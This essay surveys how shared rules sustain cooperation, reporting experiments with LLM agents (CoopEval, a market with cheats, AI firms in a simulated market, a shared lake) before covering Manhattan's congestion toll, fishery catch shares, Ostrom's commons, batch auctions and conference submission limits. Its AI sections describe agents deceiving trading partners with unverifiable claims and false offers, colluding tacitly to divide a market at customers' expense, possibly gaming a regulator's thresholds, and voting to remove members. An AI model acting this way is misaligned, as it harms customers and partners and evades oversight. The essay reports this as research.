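Tewolde and colleagues prove that in any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers, a mediator or contracts let the players get the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation with the fuller records do the same if another round is likely enough. In the proof, everyone plays their part in the better outcome, and if anyone deviates, they all return to the original equilibrium.

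The theorem doesn't rule out the original equilibrium, universal defection, which remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If the other player defects directly, delegating and defecting both earn 1, so neither player has a reason to start using the mediator. Signing a contract also achieves nothing if the other player will reject it. The players are therefore left in something like a stag hunt.

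### CoopEval's results

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether AI agents would find the good equilibrium, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximize its own points and matched it with all the others.

The models played four dilemmas. One was the prisoner's dilemma, and another was a three-player public goods game in which contributions grow by half before the players share them. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed designs, voted on them and then chose whether to use the winning design.

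For the dilemmas in the table, 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. The stag hunt figures are points, and two players who both hunt stag get 5 each. "After selection" describes a simulated population in which the models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Dilemmas, all models equally common | Dilemmas, after selection | Stag hunt, all models equally common | Stag hunt, after selection |
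|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 3.67 | 5.00 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | – | 4.89 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – | 4.96 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 4.71 | 5.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4.33 | 5.00 |

Without a mechanism, almost every model defected in the dilemmas. GPT-4o was the exception, and selection removed it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that used the mechanism well, and welfare rose almost to its maximum. In groups of 64, however, Willis and colleagues found that imitation spread selfish programs even though the games were repeated.

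The order of the mechanisms nearly reverses in the stag hunt. Reputation, which helped least in the dilemmas, helped most here. Contracts helped least, perhaps because they confused GPT-4o and Qwen. Selection led to the best result even without a mechanism. The players' interests don't conflict in a stag hunt, so they may need only a record that makes a partner predictable, and payments may add little.

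Reputation seems to have worked poorly in the dilemmas because of how the models used the records. Tewolde and colleagues calculate that the incentives were strong enough to sustain cooperation. But models were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, and the fuller records made cooperation rarer.

### From two players to three

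Group size seems to matter, judging by the scores for individual games. Selfish players can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent, both in the prisoner's dilemma and in the three-player public goods game. Yet repetition achieved 77 percent of the possible gain with two players and 33 percent with three. Mediation's share fell from 83 to 47 percent, while contracts achieved 84 percent with two players and 88 percent with three. One likely reason is that a player who punishes a free-rider by no longer contributing also hurts the third player, whereas a contract can charge the free-rider alone.

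Contracts also allowed some models to exploit others. In the public goods game, Claude earned an average of 0.85, less than the 1 that each player gets when nobody contributes. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Earnings varied widely between repetitions, but the averages show that a contract can raise the total while leaving one party worse off than with no contract. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

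The experiment's software carried out every contract and mediator's plan exactly, and all the records were accurate, but real contracts need someone to interpret and enforce them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two agents cross a board on which each might need the other to pay for some of its steps. In one version, software executed the contract, and a party that couldn't make a promised payment scored zero for the whole game. In another, a separate AI model read the agents' negotiation before each move and decided whether their agreement covered that move. Contracts could produce better joint results than trade alone in this study.

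Even perfect enforcement covers only what the contract mentions. A contract for machine parts can specify their number and delivery date but not every way the supplier might cut corners. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) cites a proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts are incomplete in this way, no mechanism can close the whole gap between selfish play and the best joint outcome. Agents that give some weight to the group's welfare can close it, so better metrics are still useful alongside mechanisms.

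### A market with cheats

Ng and Shen ran a larger test with 18 self-interested agents, all using DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so it had to trade, but it could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. After 50 rounds, the researchers began adding programmed traders that always cheated. There were 16 of them by the end. The figures are the average honest agent's total earnings:

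| Mechanism | First 50 rounds, before the cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Public regulator with fines | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Courts | 206 | 852 |
| Punishment by other traders | 189 | 685 |

Trade did well with communication only, whereas cooperation did not do well in CoopEval's games without a mechanism. But the trading agents met the same neighbours repeatedly and remembered how each had behaved, so even the communication-only condition included repetition.

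Mediation, a free service that a trader could use in one step, ranked first. Contracts, which ranked first in CoopEval, ranked below communication alone here. Signing took several steps, agents refused many contracts, and parties broke 21 percent of those that came due. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with communication alone.

Punishing a cheat cost the punisher 1 and the cheat 3. Ng and Shen blame the poor result on agents that left this cost to others (the second-order free-rider problem), but that can't be the full explanation. If nobody had punished anyone, earnings should have matched those with communication only, but actual earnings were 41 percent lower before any programmed cheats arrived. Similarly, Ng and Shen argue that fees deterred agents from using the courts, but unused courts shouldn't have reduced earnings by a third.

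*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose each round between a group that could punish free-riders and one that couldn't, and punishing was again costly. Ng and Shen report that agents using conventional models contributed 69 to 94 percent in that experiment, while agents using reasoning models contributed 27 to 63 percent. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) notes that people in laboratory experiments have voluntarily moved to groups with sanctions.

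Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with AI agents that cheated. The most effective attack cut honest traders' earnings by 13.3 percent. Its agents described real trades but added claims about a partner's motives that nobody could check, and made tempting offers they didn't intend to honour. An earlier, cruder attack had raised earnings by 14 percent. Each condition was run only once, so chance could explain differences of that size. Mediation's 29 percent lead over communication alone is therefore more convincing than the order of the mechanisms in the middle of the table.

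### Public rules with penalties

A written rule may achieve little unless breaking it has consequences. *Institutional AI* tested this in a simulated market where two firms, each run by an AI model, sold two products. The firms couldn't communicate, but they often divided the market, with each concentrating on one product. Severe collusion of this kind occurred in 50 percent of 90 runs without rules. A ban in the agents' instructions reduced the rate only to 44.4 percent. With a public regulator that issued warnings, fines and suspensions, it fell to 5.6 percent.

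The regulator was a program that watched quantities and market shares and applied published penalties. The paper gives a simple condition for deterrence. If *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, S the size of the penalty and Δπ the extra profit from colluding, then deterrence requires

*p* × S ≥ Δπ.

For example, if collusion earns a firm an extra $100 and has a 25 percent chance of leading to a penalty, the penalty must be at least $400 to make collusion unprofitable.

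The firms still broke the rules often. The regulator issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty. The study scored collusion by market concentration and specialization, which the regulator was also monitoring, so the firms might have learned to stay within those limits while keeping prices high in some other way. The paper acknowledges that fixed thresholds are open to such gaming. But the regulator changed more than the collusion score, since the firms' profits fell by 16 percent, partly because of the fines.

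### Cooperation at others' expense

For the firms, dividing the market was successful cooperation, but it harmed their customers. Each firm held back from competing in the market for the other's product, and repeated play was enough to sustain this without any communication between them. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) defines collusion as coordination by some agents to advance their interests at the expense of other participants.

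These mechanisms can support collusion as well as useful cooperation, because they respond only to the payoffs of the parties that use them. A mediator that guarantees honest trades could also set a high price for every seller that delegates to it, and a contract could make a seller pay its rivals for offering a discount. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues recommend caution in using their results. Preventing collusion requires a rule made by or for people outside the agreement, as with the regulator in *Institutional AI*. Making cooperation harder in general would also prevent useful cooperation.

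### Agreeing on the mechanism

Optimizers that need a coordination mechanism first have to agree on one. Suppose two firms could share a gain of 10 by signing a contract, but one proposes a 6 to 4 split and the other a 4 to 6 split. Both firms would be better off with either contract than with none, but if each insists on its own proposal, they get no contract. The firms also can't avoid the problem by each promising payments unilaterally. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Jackson and Wilkie that such promises don't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

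CoopEval avoided most of this difficulty by imposing a procedure. Each agent proposed one design and then voted for every design it approved of, with ties broken at random. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. The researchers considered letting agents choose freely among all the proposals, but expected a severe coordination problem when several were alike. The agents could therefore agree on a mechanism because the researchers had already given them another one, the vote.

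A vote doesn't guarantee that a group adopts the rules it needs. Rehm let the five agents that shared a lake write binding laws as short programs, test them and vote on them. With the lake at full capacity, 75 percent of these groups lasted 12 rounds without anyone running out of fish, compared with 52.5 percent of groups that could only talk, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake's capacity fell to 65 tons, only 5 percent of groups lasted that long, with or without laws.

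In the harshest version, capacity fell to 56 tons, too little to feed five agents from the catch alone, so a group without savings had to remove someone or let someone starve. Across all versions, laws whose preview named a member to remove made up 16.9 percent of proposals, but only 1.6 percent of those laws passed. When Rehm gave agents one removal law under controlled conditions, they approved it 8 percent of the time if the preview named the victim and 55 percent if the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Approval depended heavily on how the ballot presented the law, though the removal was equally permanent either way.

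### One controller or many institutions?

A single controller would remove the need for optimizers to agree. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues against this approach but first gives the case for it: independent actors can race, collude or deadlock, and one well-aligned system may be easier to make safe than many systems whose interactions nobody understands. The case is strong when all the optimizers have the same owner, as in Waymo's fleet.

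*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* replies that a single system would still have to deal with people, institutions and other algorithms once in use, without having been designed to do so. If its goal were slightly wrong, no other system could check it. The people affected also need ways to contribute what they know and to contest decisions, or they may stop accepting the arrangement. These are good reasons not to put one controller in charge of parties with different goals. But separate agents provide a check only if they differ, since five copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, whatever institution they belong to.

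Rehm's experiment included a small test of central control. In the harshest version of the lake, one of the five agents could enact any valid law alone. This agent's removal laws all took effect, yet only 15 percent of groups lasted without anyone starving, compared with 2.5 percent under majority voting. That difference could be due to chance. Groups that kept the vote but began with a shared reserve of 100 units reached 27.5 percent, as did groups whose agents reasoned for longer. The vote was therefore not the only obstacle. The agent in control also needed fish, so the test is weak evidence of how an impartial controller would perform.

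A mediator offers some central control without making it compulsory. A navigation service, one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, could act as a central planner for all the drivers who let it choose their routes, while everyone else chose their own. Drivers who thought the service treated them unfairly could leave it. Leaving would protect them less once nearly everyone had joined, because they would still have to use roads filled with the service's traffic.

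## How have shared rules worked in roads, fisheries and markets?

Drivers can stop using a navigation service, but anyone who drives into lower Manhattan has to pay New York's congestion charge. In many fisheries, the rules assign each boat a share of the catch instead of charging for entry, and a proposed reform of stock exchanges would change when trades take place.

### A charge for entering Manhattan

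Since January 5, 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times, and 75 percent less overnight. The toll is between $14.40 and $21.60 for trucks and buses, and passengers pay 75 cents per taxi trip and $1.50 per ride-hailing trip. This is a crude version of the toll on Pigou's narrow road, because the driver of a private car pays the same for driving one block in the zone as for driving there all day.

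Fewer vehicles now enter the toll zone. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) runs much of the region's public transport and collects the toll. Its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) shows entries down 11 percent over January to October 2025, and miles driven in the zone down 7.1 percent over January to September. The baseline for entries is an estimate. The MTA took counts from October 2023 and adjusted them for the season, according to slides from the Transportation Research Board (TRB).

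Comparing the toll's second year with its first is more reliable, because the same cameras counted entries in both years. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 percent lower than a year earlier, so traffic had not risen again.

Whether the streets are faster depends on the measure:

| Speed measure | Compared with | Result |
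|---|---|---|
| Google Maps data for streets in the zone | An estimate of speeds without the toll | 11% faster |
| MTA figure for the zone and the untolled highways beside it, January to October 2025 | The same months of 2024 | 4.6% faster |
| City's yellow-taxi indicator | Earlier readings | 6.5 mph, the lowest in the city's open records |

The Google Maps estimate comes from *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026), which used data from other large US cities to estimate how New York's traffic would have moved without a toll. A comparison with the previous year can't separate the toll's effect from everything else that changed. If the Google Maps and MTA figures covered the same roads and hours, together they would imply that speeds would have fallen by about 6 percent without the toll. Their coverage doesn't match that closely, but they show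 how a toll can work while drivers notice little improvement. The Google Maps estimate is the best guide to the toll's effect, although it relies on other cities being a good stand-in for New York.

The gain shrank from 15 percent in the first four months to 10 percent afterwards, probably because some drivers returned once they learned the streets were faster. When a city builds a new road, returning drivers can use up the whole gain, but here each driver still has to pay, which keeps some away.

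### Who pays and who gains

Opponents expected the toll to push traffic onto other roads. Cook and colleagues checked this by calculating the share of drivers on each stretch of road who also drove in the zone before the toll. Where that share was at least 80 percent, as in the main tunnels into Manhattan, speeds rose by 6.4 percent. Where it was below 20 percent, speeds on highways and main roads still rose by 1 to 1.5 percent. The first version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), found that speeds on Bronx roads had dropped by 2.5 percent in the first two months. With more data, the researchers found little evidence of slowdowns anywhere that offset the gains.

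Drivers who pay the $9 toll save little time. The average trip into the zone took 36 minutes before the toll, and speeds on such trips have since risen by 3.7 percent, which saves about 1.3 minutes. Trips out of the zone are 6.2 percent faster, so a return trip of the same length saves about 2.1 minutes. On these averages, the round trip is 3.4 minutes shorter, which is worth $9 only to someone who values their time at at least about $160 an hour.

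Most of the benefit to drivers goes to people who don't pay. Trips entirely outside the zone became only 0.4 to 1.9 percent faster, but there are far more of them than trips that pay the charge. In an earlier version of their paper, Cook and colleagues estimated that drivers as a whole gained at least $14.3 million a week, not counting anything the revenue buys. On Pigou's roads, by contrast, drivers gain nothing until someone spends the revenue. New York's drivers do better because people who never enter the zone share bridges and highways with people who do.

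A small drop in traffic can also have a large effect on a road that is close to jamming. The first version of the study compared the Queensboro Bridge with the Holland Tunnel. Traffic density changed by similar amounts on both, but speeds rose by over 5 mph more on the bridge, because it had been at a point where a few extra cars slow everyone sharply. Traffic counts alone are therefore a poor guide to what a toll achieves.

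The benefits are spread fairly evenly across neighbourhoods of different incomes, but a $9 charge is a larger burden for a poorer driver. Low-income residents can get half off after their first ten trips in a month. The toll had raised $468 million after expenses by the end of October 2025. The MTA is using the money for public transport, so people who gave up driving may be partly compensated by better service. The car toll is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

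### Traffic that changed form

Some traffic shifted to other kinds of vehicle or to other times. Between 2025 and 2026, weekday entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 percent, but entries by taxis and other for-hire vehicles rose by 2 percent and now make up more than a third of the total. Cook and colleagues cite Ostrovsky and Yang's argument that the charge on for-hire vehicles is too low, because a taxi trip probably adds as much congestion as a private car trip. If so, some of the space that private cars gave up has gone to vehicles that pay less than the cost of the delay they cause.

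The overnight discount gives drivers a reason to arrive before the full toll begins. Pandit (2025), in *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing*, used records of visits to businesses and found a shift of 5.75 percent around the 5 a.m. weekday boundary but none at the other boundaries. Large trucks save more by coming at night, when they pay $5.40 instead of $21.60. Streetsblog NYC, a news site that supports the toll, credits it with moving deliveries overnight in *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong* (2026). A truck that delivers at night causes less delay, so avoiding the full toll this way is not gaming.

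The evidence on side effects is more mixed. In ABC7 New York's *Has Congestion Pricing reduced 911 response times?* (2026), the fire department said response times were "basically flat", with firefighters arriving one second faster on average in 2025 than in 2024. But *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, which covers about 1.6 million medical emergencies, estimates that ambulance travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds near the 60th Street boundary. The two results concern different services and areas. The ambulance study also had to account for a new order to take patients to the nearest hospital, which could have shortened trips even without the toll.

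Air quality barely changed. Vehicles produce only about 14 percent of the city's fine-particle pollution, according to the NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling*. At that share, a 7 percent cut in driving would remove about 1 percent of the particles, which is hard to detect. *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* (Warren, 2026) reports that the department also found no increase in pollution beside highways outside the zone, where some planners had feared that trucks avoiding Manhattan would make the air worse.

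### From a race for fish to individual shares

Regulators usually try to prevent overfishing by limiting the total catch. If they set the limit well and enforce it, the fish survive, but the boats still compete for them. Suppose ten boats can each land 10 tons a day, and the season closes when the fleet has landed 1,000 tons. The season lasts ten days and each boat gets 100 tons. If every boat buys equipment that doubles its daily catch, the season lasts five days and each boat still gets 100 tons. All ten have paid for equipment that left them no better off, like trading firms that all buy the same faster link. Yet a boat that didn't buy the equipment when the others did would have caught less.

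By the early 1990s, the Alaskan halibut season in the main areas had shrunk to two or three openings a year of about 24 hours each. Crews fished through bad weather because there were so few openings, and processors had to freeze most of the catch because it arrived all at once. In 1995 regulators gave individual fishers guaranteed shares of the total catch, so they no longer had to race other boats, and the season grew to about eight months.

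Halibut could be exceptional, but Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish*, examined 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares. They matched each one with a similar fishery that had not adopted them, compared how the seasons changed, and found strong evidence that catch shares lengthened seasons on average. The matching supports the conclusion that the shares slowed the race, because a general change in fish prices or fuel costs should have affected the matched fisheries too.

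It is harder to establish that shares protect the fish. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), Costello, Gaines and Lynham compared 121 fisheries with catch shares to more than 11,000 without them, using records from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below a tenth of its highest recorded level. By 2003, the proportion of collapsed fisheries was about half as high among those with catch shares. But governments may have introduced shares mainly where fisheries were already healthy or well run. Costello and colleagues tried to correct for this but could not assign the policy at random. Fisheries with catch shares also have a limit on the total catch, which many of the others lacked, so the limit may explain much of the difference.

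The shares create a different contest, over who owns them. Governments have often given them free to boat owners in proportion to past catches, which rewards those who fished hardest and leaves out crew members and newcomers. If fishers expect such an allocation, they have a reason to catch more beforehand. Where owners can sell their shares, large companies may buy up many of them, and small ports can lose their fleets. In 2007 the United Nations Human Rights Committee sided with two fishermen whom Iceland had prosecuted for fishing without a quota. It found that Iceland's system discriminated in favour of those who had received permanent shares based on their catches in the early 1980s. Alaska's halibut programme limits how much any one person can own, but this makes the fleet somewhat less efficient because it keeps smaller and less profitable boats in business.

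Fishers can game the shares too. If the rules count only fish brought ashore, a crew can throw back small fish and use its quota for larger, more valuable ones. Many of the discarded fish die uncounted, so the weight landed is no longer a sound measure of what the fleet has killed, and regulators need observers or cameras on board.

### Commons that users govern themselves

Governments set these shares, but users have also devised their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described Törbel, a Swiss village whose farmers share summer pastures in the mountains. Unlike Hardin's herdsman, each farmer has a limit on how many cows they may graze there. Under a rule recorded in 1517, nobody may send more cows to the pasture than they can feed through the winter, which stops farmers from bringing in extra cows for the summer just to use the free grass.

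The villagers also elected an official who could fine anyone who sent too many cows. He could keep half the fine, which gave him a reason to check.

Ostrom compared communities that had sustained a shared resource for generations with others that had failed. She found eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet. Users know who may draw on the resource and where its boundaries lie, and the rules suit local conditions. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Monitors are users or answer to users. Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, and users can settle disputes cheaply. The government respects the users' right to organize. In larger systems, local groups form part of wider ones.

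Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for Ostrom's eight conditions. The evidence comes mostly from case studies, so it can't establish how often a community that adopted all eight would succeed. The conditions also describe communities whose members know one another and expect to stay. Villagers can notice an extra cow, but nobody on a blockchain can tell whether a thousand new trading bots belong to one owner. Ostrom's work therefore refutes the claim that a commons needs either private owners or the state, but it doesn't show that strangers can manage one without either.

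### Auctions instead of races for speed

Catch shares remove the reward for arriving first by dividing the catch in advance. An exchange can't divide trading profits in advance, but it can ignore tiny differences in when orders arrive. The auctions Budish and colleagues propose would collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price.

Suppose a firm has offered to sell a share for £10.00 when news raises its value to £10.05. On an ordinary exchange, the first buyer to arrive earns 5 pence. In an auction, six buyers who have seen the same news compete on price and bid it up to about £10.05, so the seller gets the 5 pence. The seller also has until the end of the interval to cancel. A speed advantage of 10 millionths of a second would matter only if the news came that close to the cutoff, which would happen about one time in 10,000, so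 a faster link would rarely pay for itself.

The idea has had little direct testing in large stock markets. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds for years, but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. European exchanges offer short periodic auctions, which became more popular in 2018 after the European Union limited trading in dark pools, venues that hide orders until they trade. European regulators then examined whether traders were using the auctions to get around that limit. These auctions run alongside continuous markets, where the races can continue.

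If only one exchange switched to batch auctions, rivals might take some of its business, including that of the fast traders who provide much of its volume. The case for batch auctions therefore rests mainly on theory and on the measured size of the races. No adoption so far has shown that they would end the spending on speed.

### Limits on conference papers

Scientific conferences have recently had to ration another shared resource, the attention of expert reviewers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the limit to AI tools making it much easier to write papers that make progress on important problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem. An extra paper may improve its author's chances of getting into the conference, but it leaves reviewers less time for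 everyone else's papers.

Submissions to STOC probably about doubled despite the limit. Its public list had 1,665 papers in early November 2026, and the explanation of the rules gives about 800 submissions for the two previous conferences. That figure is probably for each conference, because the organizers forecast 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027 after seeing rises of 50 and 66 percent at two similar conferences. The organizers' committee has 99 members, so there were about 17 papers per member, compared with eight if earlier committees were the same size.

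The final number may be lower. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* required a video for each paper by November 16 and treated papers without one as withdrawn. The list predates that deadline, while the earlier totals may leave out papers that their authors withdrew.

The count shows that the rules did not keep submissions at their old level, but it does not show whether the limit had any effect. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, and STOC introduced several other rules at the same time. The limit may have constrained at least a few authors, since one name appears on five consecutive entries in the list. A better test would count the authors who submitted exactly five papers and those who had submitted more in earlier years.

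The limit also applies to each author, not to the conference as a whole, so 333 people working alone could submit 1,665 papers without breaking it. It resembles a fishery that limits each boat's catch but not the number of boats. AI tools make it easier for more people to submit.

ICLR, a much larger machine learning conference, has the same difficulty. For 2027 it limited each author to 20 papers, although fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had exceeded that the year before. A second rule allows newcomers only one paper if none of its authors is qualified to review for the conference. This rule could have a larger effect, because about 20 percent of submissions in 2026 had no qualified author. But STOC's organizers put ICLR's 2027 submissions at 60,000, up from 20,000 the year before.

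Submitters can also game the newcomer rule by adding a qualified reviewer who did none of the work as a coauthor. ICLR's organizers acknowledge that their policy creates an incentive for such "gift authorships" and say they are watching for them. STOC's limit creates an incentive to leave a name off instead. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theoretical computer scientists, warns that the limit might hurt students with an active adviser. A professor who had worked on eight papers with students would have to choose which five to submit, or take their name off the other three.

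The video requirement discourages extra submissions by making each one take more of its authors' time, even if AI wrote the paper in an afternoon. The video has to last 20 to 30 minutes and show an author explaining the work. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors who understand their paper need little extra effort, but those who don't must learn it or risk rejection. According to the blog post, some authors will probably read out AI-written scripts, and the videos may disadvantage people who aren't native speakers of English.

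None of these rules reduces what researchers gain from having more papers. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) discusses a proposal from a group of theory faculty that would reduce it. Under it, hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, in addition to any earlier ones, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. A fourth new paper would add nothing to an application unless it was better than one of the other three. But candidates apply to many departments at once, so they would still have a reason to write more papers if only a few departments adopted the limit.
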